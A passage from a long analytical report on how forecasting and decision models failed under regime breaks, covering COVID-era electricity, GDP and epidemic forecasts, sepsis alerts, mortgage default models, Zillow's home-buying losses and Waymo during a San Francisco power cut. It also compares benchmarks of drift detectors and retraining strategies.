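Over all the test periods, including the level and a similar seasonal term raised the average error for France from 3.53 to 3.76 GW and reduced it for Germany from 2.40 to 2.32 GW. Zimmermann and Ziel then added a variable that marked the lockdown weeks, so the model could attribute a fall of 5.6 GW in France to the lockdown and return to the earlier level afterwards. This reduced the errors to 3.60 GW in France and 2.29 GW in Germany. But a forecaster could not have achieved these errors at the time, because the variable used lockdown dates that nobody knew when the forecasts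 would have been made. The results only show how much knowing the dates would have helped.

In April 2020, forecasters could not tell from demand data alone whether the fall in demand would last. This mattered little for forecasts one day ahead, since the next day would probably be similar either way, but it was the main question for forecasts of the following winter.

### Estimates of economic growth

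Governments publish a quarter's economic growth about a month after the quarter ends. Until then, economists rely on nowcasts, which estimate current growth from monthly figures such as employment and retail sales. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published one, the Staff Nowcast, since 2016. It is a dynamic factor model, which explains the movements of many series by a few common factors:

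series = average + loadings × factors + error specific to the series

Extreme data made the New York Fed's Staff Nowcast hard to estimate. American employers cut about 20 million jobs in April 2020. Standard estimation methods square each deviation, so if a normal monthly change is 200,000 jobs, April 2020 has as much influence as 10,000 normal months. The New York Fed suspended the model in September 2021 and relaunched it two years later, according to its blog, Liberty Street Economics.

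Economists disagreed about how to handle the pandemic months when estimating a model. Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song favored leaving out the most extreme months. Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri kept them but allowed for shocks to be temporarily much larger. The choice can make little difference to the estimated relations. If shocks in April 2020 are assumed to be 100 times their usual size, that month gets one ten-thousandth of the usual weight, which is close to leaving it out. The choice matters more for uncertainty. A model estimated without the extreme months will give another such shock almost no probability, but keeping those months requires an assumption about how quickly shocks return to their usual size.

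*The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes a relaunched model that keeps the pandemic data. The new version lets the size of shocks vary over time, and adds a separate allowance for one-off outliers and a "COVID" factor that is active only from March to September 2020. To test it, the paper reconstructs the estimates the model would have produced each week with the data available at the time.

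The reconstructed model missed the start of the recession. In late April 2020, the day before the first official estimate, it estimated first-quarter growth at an annual rate of 0.6 percent, while the official figure was −4.8 percent. Its estimate for the second quarter had fallen to −16.4 percent by mid-April. When the April job figures arrived in early May, the estimate dropped to −143.1 percent, which is impossible because output cannot fall by more than 100 percent. Its final estimate was −36.6 percent, fairly close to the official −32.9 percent.

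The system's stated uncertainty was much too small. Its final range for the second quarter should have had a 68 percent chance of containing the outcome. That range was 2.8 percentage points wide, and the estimate missed by 3.7 points. For the third quarter, the range was 2.7 points wide and the estimate missed by 8.2 points.

The reconstruction also benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have known in April 2020 that the model would need a special factor until September. The model's typical final error rose from 1.1 percentage points in 2006 to 2019 to 2.8 points from late 2020 to early 2023, though the later figure covers only ten quarters, when growth was unusually erratic. The New York Fed's Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center was still publishing the nowcast in August 2026.

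### Epidemic forecasts

Forecasting the epidemic itself was harder because the process kept changing as new variants spread faster, governments changed the rules and people changed their behavior. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Dozens of teams sent it weekly forecasts of cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, with ranges for each. The Hub combined the forecasts by taking their median.

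*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) compared 9.7 million case forecasts with a deliberately naive baseline. The baseline predicts that next month's weekly figures will equal last week's, and bases its range on the size of past changes. Only 7 of 22 teams beat it for states, and 11 did so for the country as a whole.

Most teams did worst when cases were rising or falling quickly, which is when a forecast would have been most useful. The baseline, which never predicts a rise or a fall, beat most teams in these phases only because its ranges were wider. Suppose cases go from 1,000 to 1,500 in a week. A team predicted 1,200, with a 95 percent range of 1,100 to 1,300, and the baseline predicted 1,000, with a range of 400 to 1,600. The team's central forecast was closer. But the usual score for a 95 percent range, where lower is better,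 is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The team therefore scores 8,200 and the baseline 1,200. The evaluation averaged scores of this kind over several ranges.

The forecasting teams didn't foresee the turning points in the pandemic, and they were too confident that there would be none. The overconfidence is easier to fix, since a forecaster can widen the forecast ranges without knowing when the next wave will come. But very wide ranges are of little use to a hospital that has to decide how many nurses to hire.

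The direction of the errors suggests many forecasts extended the recent trend. Teams generally predicted too few cases while numbers were rising and too many while they were falling. Forecasts of an increase were most common for weeks when cases were peaking. This looks like stale persistence, though a peak doesn't always involve a regime break. A wave can end because fewer people are left to infect, with no change in the underlying process. The arrival of the Omicron variant in late 2021 was a much clearer break and produced the worst scores of the period.

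Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* that forecasts can also alter an epidemic. But if people heeded a warning, cases would fall below the forecast, and during the surges they ended up above it.

Combining forecasts helped again. The Hub's median forecast was one of only two that did better than the baseline in every phase of the epidemic. The other combined three machine learning models, whose weights its team chose by hand each week. That team stopped submitting in June 2021 and never faced the Delta and Omicron waves, so its success may not contradict the electricity competition, where changes by hand did harm. Weights learned from past accuracy did not improve on the simple median. Lopez and colleagues suggest that there was too little history to learn from and that teams came and went. An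 electricity forecaster, by contrast, sees 24 new outcomes every day. *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden* reports that individual models did better than the median in Germany and Poland during the second wave.

Forecasts of deaths were more reliable than forecasts of cases, and most teams beat the baseline on them. Deaths follow reported cases by weeks, so a rise in cases gives advance notice, much as Italy's lockdown gave advance notice of changes in French electricity demand. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models, 24 of which used case data. Cases have no equally dependable early signal. Researchers have tried internet searches, medical claims and wastewater, with modest or mixed results. But by the time reported cases signal a rise in deaths, many of the infections have already happened.

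The CDC's checks showed early on that the Hub's combined forecast was overconfident. In November 2020, its 95 percent ranges for cases one week ahead contained the true figure in fewer than half of the states and territories. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, after the same thing had happened in later surges. In the last set it posted, the reported numbers fell outside the 95 percent range in most places, even one week ahead.

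## Decision systems in hospitals, lending, home buying and driving

A decision to make a loan, buy a house or stop a car in traffic is harder to undo than a demand forecast, which the forecaster can correct the next day. When a policy makes decisions like these, the harm from a regime break depends on the size of the policy's errors, how many decisions the operator lets it make, and whether the people who should take over can cope.

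### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The model uses a form of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

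Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. A score of 6 triggered an alert, and they counted at most one alert per patient per day. These are daily averages for all the hospitals together:

| Week | Patients | Alerts | Alerts per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4 |
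| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4 |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6 |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2 |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5 |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0 |

The share of patients with alerts rose from 9 percent three weeks before the first case to 21 percent three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43 percent, although the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients.

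Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so these figures do not prove that it fell. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were missing. If that had been the only change, and none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, and the share of patients with alerts would have risen to 14 percent. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual, or whom the model wrongly scored as sicker. Many patients really were very sick, since more than a quarter of those hospitalized in the first wave went to intensive care or died.

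Even correct sepsis alerts may have been less useful during the COVID-19 pandemic, because hospitals had designed their responses to them mainly for bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is caused by a virus.

The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had complained that there were too many. Tracking the share of patients with alerts might have revealed the problem sooner. Averaged across 24 hospitals, that share stayed between 8.5 and 9.6 percent in the eight weeks before the first case. One week after the first case it was 10.6 percent, while the total number of alerts was still normal. A single hospital's figures vary more than this average, so the hospital might have needed longer to be sure, but it would not have had to wait for anyone to confirm which patients had sepsis.

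The model's output gave no sign that conditions had changed, so the model alone probably comes closest to stale persistence. The Michigan hospital as a whole came closer to graceful failure, because its staff noticed the problem and used their own judgment instead. Nobody has shown whether patients did better or worse without the alerts.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. It was more accurate than the original in all four. But when they set the threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in one system and 37 in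 another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

Tuning a model to one hospital does not prepare it for a sudden change there. The test of the new version used data from 2023 to 2025, which contain nothing like March 2020, so it can't show how that version would handle such a change. Researchers have used other hospital data to test whether retraining helps. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

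### What British banks reported

In a Bank of England survey of August 2020, about 35 percent of banks, or about nine, reported worse performance from their machine learning models. The survey had a good sample of 17 British banks and nine foreign banks with British operations, which together held about 88 percent of the assets in British banking.

The banks' answers are weaker evidence than the sample suggests. The survey counted banks rather than models, so it can't show what share of models got worse. Banks also could not report failures they had not yet noticed. Mistakes in a credit model take months to appear, because lenders often count a loan as in default only after 90 days of missed payments. In August 2020, many British borrowers also had permission to postpone payments, which could delay the signs of a mistake further. The banks were answering their own regulator, which gave them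 a reason to play down problems.

The survey is reasonable evidence that the pandemic harmed models at several banks, though more banks may have been affected. It doesn't show whether those banks switched to a fallback or kept using the models, so their responses can't be classified as graceful or stale. The Bank concluded that firms need to check their models continuously instead of relying on one-off tests.

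### Mortgage default models before 2008

Before the financial crisis, lenders, investors and rating agencies used statistical models to estimate how many borrowers would default. The models badly underestimated defaults on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) traces part of this underestimate to a change in how lenders behaved.

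A lender can learn things about a borrower that never enter the records. For example, a loan officer may find out that the borrower is likely to lose their job, or that an appraiser has overvalued the house. Gathering this information costs money, and it pays off mainly if the lender will bear the loss from a default. But through securitization, lenders were increasingly selling their loans to investors, who pooled them into securities. The investors could not verify unrecorded information, so they did not pay extra for it.

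Suppose an interview costs a lender $200 and prevents an average of $1,000 in losses on each loan. A lender that keeps 70 percent of its loans saves an average of $700 per interview, so the interviews are worthwhile. A lender that keeps 15 percent saves $150, which is less than the interview costs, so it has no financial reason to continue. The securitized share of new subprime loans rose from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006.

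Once lenders stop checking, borrowers with the same recorded data are worse risks on average than before. This is a concept shift of the kind Lucas described.

In a 2009 version of the paper, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to about 268,000 subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2000. Its inputs included the borrower's credit score, the interest rate, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and how much documentation the borrower had provided. They then froze the model and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years:

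| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% |

The default predictions fell partly because borrowers' average credit score rose from 611 in 2001 to 636 in 2006. Over the same period, the share of borrowers who defaulted doubled.

Falling house prices explain some of the later errors, but not the earlier ones. Two years after lenders issued the 2004 loans, national house prices were still higher than at the time of issue, yet the model missed more than half of the defaults on those loans.

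Retraining would have helped, but not enough. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model on all loans from 1997 to 2005, its error for 2006 loans fell from 25.5 to 15.1 percentage points. Adding the change in house prices over the following two years, which no lender could have known in advance, reduced the error to 6.1 points. Even the 15.1-point error is lower than a lender could have achieved at the start of 2006, when two-year default results were complete only for loans made in 2003 or earlier.

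Two other findings support the explanation based on lenders' behavior. Even with yearly refitting, the error for 2006 loans was 20.1 points for borrowers with little documentation, for whom unrecorded information matters most, and 9.8 points for those with full documentation. Securitization was still fairly low in 1999, and when Rajan and colleagues used loans from 1997 and 1998 to predict defaults on that year's poorly documented loans, the error was less than one point.

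Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, argue that securitization can't fully explain why default models fail. They studied mortgages of all kinds issued from 2004 to 2016 and found that the models kept failing after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. A model fitted to 2006 loans predicted 37 percent too few defaults on 2007 home purchase loans and 52 percent too few on refinancing loans. Even when given the later changes in house prices, interest rates and unemployment, it predicted 12 percent too few on purchase loans and 32 percent too few on refinancing loans. A random forest, a more flexible method that combines the votes of many decision trees, usually did worse than logistic regression.

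Models also overpredicted defaults. One fitted to 2007 home-purchase loans predicted 4.6 times as many defaults in 2015 as occurred. A lender that relied on it would have turned away many good borrowers and might never have discovered the mistake, because it wouldn't have seen them repay.

The two studies are compatible, since a change in the economy can break a model of loan defaults even if lenders behave as before. The errors on loans from 2001 to 2004 are the best evidence that lenders' behavior mattered too, because house prices were rising then. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history may make a model worse by mixing data from different regimes, but Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable, though it did little for the random forest. A long history probably helps if the next regime resembles one in the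 data, but it can't help much if lenders start doing something new.

The default models are a clear case of stale persistence, and their use probably helped cause the break. Investors who valued loans by recorded data alone gave lenders a reason to stop gathering other information. The rating agencies also reacted late. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent in November 2007, four months after the prices of top-rated subprime securities began to plunge.

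### Zillow's home-buying business

A company can also turn a moderate forecasting error into a large loss by acting on it too often. In 2018, the American property website Zillow started Zillow Offers, which used an algorithm to estimate what homes would sell for, then bought, renovated and resold them. On November 2, 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced it would close the business. It had reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to get back. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices were much harder to forecast than the company had expected.

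The size of the loss also depended on how many homes Zillow bought. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The $304 million loss is about $31,000 per home bought. With the same average loss, buying only as many homes as it sold would have cost Zillow about $95 million.

Buying so many homes probably also made forecasting harder. Zillow could not renovate and resell them fast enough, and it had paused buying because of the backlog about two weeks before it announced the closure (Newsday, *Zillow to close its home-flipping division, lay off 25% of staff*). The longer a home waited for renovation, the further ahead Zillow had to forecast its price. It had found prices too hard to forecast more than six months ahead, and the business also needed too much capital (ZDNet, *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home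 buying business*).

A company that buys homes can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of its offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If owners know what their homes are worth and accept only the high offers, the company loses $20,000 on every purchase. Zillow's announcement does not show how much this contributed to its losses, or how much managers adjusted the algorithm's prices.

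After the announcement, Zillow sold its remaining homes faster and at much smaller losses than it had forecast, losing an average of about $25,000 per home before interest, according to The Real Deal (2022). Zillow is a weaker example of a regime break than the mortgage models, because house prices had soared during the pandemic and did not crash in 2021, and its forecasts were not accurate enough for a business that had grown so large.

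The company failed fairly gracefully, in that it limited its losses by closing the business and still had $3.2 billion in cash and investments. But stopping was slow. Most of the further losses it expected were on homes it had not yet bought, presumably because it had already signed contracts for many of them, which stopping the policy did not cancel.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, had many driverless taxis on the city's streets. It had designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, though a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

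During the San Francisco power outage, so many Waymo cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited for a reply while traffic was already heavy. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars froze mid-ride across the city. Videos showed several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

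Waymo acknowledges that the delays added to congestion, but it blames most of the gridlock on the size of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights. Its account is hard to check because it leaves out how many requests the cars sent, how long they waited and how many blocked traffic. The figure of 7,000 crossings also leaves out those that went wrong, so it can't be used as a success rate.

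As the power cut continued, city officials asked residents to stay off the streets. Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. It then began updating the whole fleet to give cars information about regional power cuts and let them cross intersections with dark traffic lights with less delay. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures.

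Waymo's driving policy handled most dark traffic lights, but the fallback failed. This mildly amplified the disruption, because each car that stopped as a precaution made traffic worse for everyone else and could also hold up other Waymo cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the driverless taxis were blocking one another. Operators may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate problem.

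### When many units need the same fallback

A small team of remote operators can support a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and ten operators, and each request takes three minutes. The operators can answer 200 requests an hour. If each car needs help once every ten hours of driving, the operators receive about 100 requests an hour, and cars rarely wait long.

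Now suppose a power cut makes each moving car ask once an hour. At first, requests arrive at 1,000 an hour. Cars stop to wait for answers until only about 200 are still moving, few enough for the operators to keep up with their requests. The other 800 are stuck, and each waits about four hours for an answer. Doubling the number of operators would still leave about 600 cars stuck. If an update let each car drive eight hours between requests, the original ten operators could keep nearly the whole fleet moving.

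Waymo's update lets the company tell all its cars about a power cut at once, instead of answering the same question for hundreds of them. The Michigan hospital also solved its problem with one decision that applied to every patient. Until then, each alert had added to the work of nurses who were already dealing with the pandemic. An operator can't assume that its usual staff will be free during a crisis, because the event that makes a policy unreliable may also keep them busy.

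Fewer requests also mean less human supervision in unusual situations. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic at some intersections. A car that treated the dark light there as an ordinary four-way stop could fail to follow an officer's directions. An update that makes cars more decisive should reduce delays, but Waymo has to make sure the cars still recognize such exceptions.

A unit also needs a safe action to take if nobody answers. For a car, this usually means leaving the traffic lane before stopping, because a car stopped in the road blocks everyone behind it. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over, but they could have caused less disruption by doing so whenever a reply took too long. The right action depends on the system. In a market, for example, a short trading halt can give buyers time to return.

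A fallback's success in small emergencies is weak evidence that it will work in a larger one. Waymo had introduced its confirmation requests when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts. A better test would simulate every car sending a request at once, with fewer operators than usual and slow communications.

Some fallbacks need no staff during the emergency. Zillow could have limited in advance how many more homes it bought than it sold, and a lender can limit how much it lends to borrowers whose risk depends heavily on unrecorded information. Such limits cost some profit in good times, but they cap the damage from a wrong forecast before anyone notices the error.

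## Comparative tests of detection and adaptation methods

Hard limits can cap the damage from an outdated policy, but someone still has to notice the problem and repair the policy. Researchers have compared many methods for both tasks on the same data. No detector has performed best across these tests, and elaborate methods to make a model robust in advance have rarely beaten ordinary retraining on recent data.

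### Watching inputs and watching outcomes

An input monitor compares the data a policy receives now with the data from its training period. It doesn't need outcomes, so it can raise an alarm quickly. An outcome monitor tracks the policy's errors, so it has to wait for outcomes, which take about a day for an electricity forecast but can take years for a mortgage.

Each type of monitor can miss changes that the other detects. In the café example, an unusually cold winter would set off an input monitor even if the sales forecasts were still accurate. The heated shelter would not set it off, because the temperatures stayed the same. Only an outcome monitor would detect that cold mornings no longer brought in customers.

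*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* measured this difference by inserting changes at known points in seven real data sets and running 14 detectors on them. The table compares ABCD(X), an input monitor, with SEED, an outcome monitor that was among the best detectors overall. The F1 score is 1 if a detector finds every change without a false alarm, and 0 if it finds none.

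| Abrupt change | ABCD(X) | SEED |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs put in a different order | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Upper half of one input's values removed | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| One class made rarer | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| One class given another's label | 0.00 | 0.37 |

The input monitor could not have detected the changed labels, because the inputs stayed the same. It also missed nearly every case in which half of one input's values disappeared, so it may miss even a change in the inputs if most inputs still look normal.

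A monitor can also raise an alarm about a harmless change. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) trained a model to recognize 100 objects photographed from angles spanning half a circle, then tested it on photographs from the other half. Their monitor detected the change, but the model recognized the objects as well as before. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* studied a real change, the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and also found that a model's performance was a poor guide to whether its input images had changed.

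The pandemic did not harm every hospital model. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested frozen models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals on records up to 2021. The models' AUROC did not change significantly from year to year. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't. Alerts did not surge either, unlike at the American hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model. The predicted probabilities for sepsis and delirium became less accurate, but not by enough to make the alerts less useful. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a company that develops such models.

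Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. An operator picks out the new cases that look least like the old data, asks a person for the correct answers, and checks the model's accuracy on them. In their tests, this required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the cases. The method works for photographs, which a person can label at once, but not for new loans, because nobody yet knows which borrowers will default.

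### How much data a detector needs

Rabanser and colleagues also measured how detection depends on the amount of data. They altered standard sets of small images, for example by rotating them or adding noise, and compared several statistical tests. The best approach did not examine the images directly. It tested whether the distribution of the model's own output probabilities had changed. The share of patients with sepsis alerts is a similar signal. The table shows how often this approach detected a change:

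| New images | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| 200 | 18% | 42% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

A large change was easier to detect with 20 images than a small change with 1,000, which is consistent with the theory of detection delay. A policy that acts once per trading day would need about four years to collect 1,000 observations.

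### Missed breaks, false alarms and delay

Recent benchmarks follow detectors through a continuous stream of data. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, showed that an outcome monitor's results depend heavily on the model it monitors. They ran three detectors on the errors of different models while the data changed gradually. CUSUM adds up evidence of a change, as described earlier. DDM raises an alarm when the error rate climbs well above its lowest level. ADWIN compares the older and newer parts of a window and drops the older part if their averages differ. These are the results for two of the models, with delays and intervals in observations:

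| Detector | Monitored model | Changes missed | Average delay | Interval between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | Naive Bayes | 40% | 518 | 9,728 |
| ADWIN | Decision tree | 20% | 603 | 6,846 |
| CUSUM | Naive Bayes | 60% | 2,858 | 91,195 |
| CUSUM | Decision tree | 40% | 975 | 70,801 |
| DDM | Naive Bayes | 70% | 2,689 | 238,456 |
| DDM | Decision tree | 40% | 711 | 1,408 |

DDM gave false alarms about 170 times as often with the decision tree as with naive Bayes, a simple method based on probabilities. DDM was the best of the three detectors with one model and the worst with the other, by a measure that combines all three columns.

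In their main test, Iovine and colleagues ran ten detectors on 16 data sets. Abrupt changes were generally easier to detect than gradual ones. ADWIN found the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while DDM and the Page-Hinkley test gave few false alarms but reacted slowly. Page-Hinkley's overall score was competitive, but in the benchmark of 14 detectors it was among the worst even after tuning. The two benchmarks used different data, settings and scoring rules, so winning one of them isn't enough reason for an operator to choose a detector.

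A detector that raises alarms too often can catch nearly every change, but most of its alarms will be false. In the benchmark of 14 detectors, GMA found between 97 and 100 percent of abrupt changes, but only 5 to 8 percent of its alarms were correct. An operator who retrained after every alarm would usually do so unnecessarily.

Poor settings can also cause constant false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors once a day for 30 simulated days on census data that did not change. One was the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It sorts each input into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin, q, with the share in the original data, p:

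PSI = sum over the bins of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

With 50 cases a day, the PSI gave a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases it did so on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 on none. With ten bins and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/50, or 0.18, just below the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. The data had 14 inputs, so at least one was almost certain to cross the threshold every day.

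The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a false alarm on only 0.4 of the 30 days with the same 50 cases. It detected a large shift in people's ages on up to 90 percent of days. The maximum mean discrepancy test rarely gave false alarms but detected almost none of the shifts at its default settings. Singh concludes that using a stricter threshold to account for repeated testing reduces false alarms, but the published counts with and without it are identical. The software may already have applied such a correction by default.

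*What Changed?* (2026) tried to eliminate false alarms by tuning each detector on unchanging data. DDM gave false alarms at every setting tried. Page-Hinkley stopped giving them only at a threshold so high that it missed every change in one test stream, and ADWIN missed 60 percent of the changes in that stream. The outcome monitors also raised alarms after a pure covariate shift. *What Changed?* counts these alarms as mistaken advice to retrain, because the relation between inputs and outcomes had not changed. That may be too strict, since a simple model that fits poorly in the new range of inputs could still benefit from retraining.

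Most of these tests are easier than real monitoring. The benchmark of 14 detectors shuffled its real data to remove any changes already in them, and it supplied every outcome immediately. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, detectors tuned on shuffled data gave alarms in 68 to 99 percent of runs when the same data arrived in their natural order, even though the researchers had inserted no change. Some of these alarms probably reflected real changes in the data, and others arose because neighboring observations resemble each other. Retuning the detectors on naturally ordered data removed the alarms, but the detectors then found almost none of the inserted changes. Market data also contain real changes and neighboring observations that resemble each other, so benchmark results are likely to overstate how well any detector would work for a trader.

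### Regime classifiers in trading

Trading systems often combine detection and adaptation in a regime classifier, which labels the current market, for example as calm or turbulent, and activates the policy meant for that category. The turbulence rule in the Dow backtest is a simple classifier of this kind. In *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching*, Asadi and Safabakhsh (2026) point out that a slow classifier keeps the wrong policy after a break, while a fast one switches needlessly.

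Suppose a classifier's daily signal is right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, and the system switches to its crisis policy after a set number of crisis signals in a row:

| Signals required | Needless switches in a calm year | Average delay after a break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.3 days |
| 3 | 1.6 | 4.8 days |
| 5 | 0.06 | 10.3 days |

If the system needs only one signal and its crisis policy is to sell everything, it leaves the market and returns about 40 times in a calm year. At 0.1 percent per trade, this costs about 8 percent of the portfolio. If it needs five signals, it almost never leaves needlessly, but the delay lasts nearly half of the 23 trading days between the market's peak and its low in 2020. Real classifiers would probably do worse, because their errors tend to come in clusters.

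Asadi and Safabakhsh try to improve the signal. Their system searches past data for periods that resemble the present and checks how each of several trading policies performed in them. A language model then uses this evidence to choose a policy. In a backtest on stocks, the system returned 34 percent with a Sharpe ratio of 0.96, compared with 26 percent and 0.74 for the best single policy. However, a higher total return does not show how quickly a system switches after a break. The approach also needs useful precedents, and there were few for March 2020.

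### When to retrain

An operator who retrains a policy can do so on a schedule or only after an alarm. Alarms seem more efficient, but *When to Retrain* (2026) found that a schedule usually worked better. This was the average accuracy after a change in synthetic data:

| | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on a schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retraining after an ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |

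Retraining whenever the error rate passed a fixed threshold gave an accuracy of 61.8 percent after abrupt changes, little better than ADWIN. The alarms were slightly ahead when old regimes kept returning, but that difference could be due to chance. On real network traffic with an abrupt change, accuracy was 88.4 percent with the schedule, 78.0 percent with the error threshold and 61.8 percent with ADWIN, although this comparison used only three streams.

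One likely reason is that a prompt alarm sounds when few observations have been collected since the break. If it sounds after 50 observations and the policy retrains on the latest 1,000, only 5 percent of the training data come from the new regime. A policy that retrains on a schedule will do so again when more of the data are new, but the alarm may not sound a second time. An operator could avoid this problem by retraining several times after each alarm.

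Other studies found alarms more useful. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that scheduled retraining was much more accurate on average than never retraining, and that retraining only after an alarm did about as well as the schedule. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* used an input monitor to decide when to update a model, with records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. The updates significantly improved the model's performance during the pandemic. These results suggest using an alarm to trigger extra retraining, and keeping a schedule in case the alarm fails.

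The gain from retraining depends on how recent the new data are. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained models on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to predict death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. For models trained on patients from 2008 to 2010, performance fell most on sepsis, with an AUROC 0.090 lower for patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, of whom 11 develop sepsis, this drop meant about one more missed case.

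Adding data from 2011 to 2016 raised the AUROC for the later patients by up to 0.049. Training on other patients from 2017 to 2019 raised it by up to another 0.071, even though there were fewer of them. No hospital could have had that last model at the start of 2017, so its AUROC is roughly the highest that frequent retraining could have achieved. The newest data did not always improve predictions of death and ventilator use.

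Operators can favor recent data even more by training on a short window or updating after every observation. Both approaches worked well in the electricity forecasts, but results are more mixed when outcomes are scarcer or old data remain useful.

### Training for robustness in advance

Some methods try to prepare a model for change so that it needs less retraining, typically by dividing the training data into periods and pushing the model to rely on patterns that hold in all of them. Guo and colleagues tested several such methods on data from 2008 to 2016. They also tried versions that used patient records from 2017 to 2019 without the outcomes. Some versions did slightly better than ordinary training on the same years and others slightly worse, but none was consistently better.

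Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, reached the same conclusion with a wider range of tasks. They trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, comparing ordinary training with 12 other methods. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for deaths in hospital, where they are the AUROC times 100:

| Task | Ordinary training | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
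| Gender of students in yearbook photos | 79.5 | 84.3 (SWA) |
| Land use in satellite images | 54.1 | 54.1 (SWA) |
| Readmission to hospital | 61.3 | 66.4 (EWC) |
| Death in hospital | 72.9 | 78.0 (CORAL-T) |
| Topics of news headlines | 70.4 | 71.2 (mixup) |
| Fields of research papers | 45.9 | 50.4 (EWC) |

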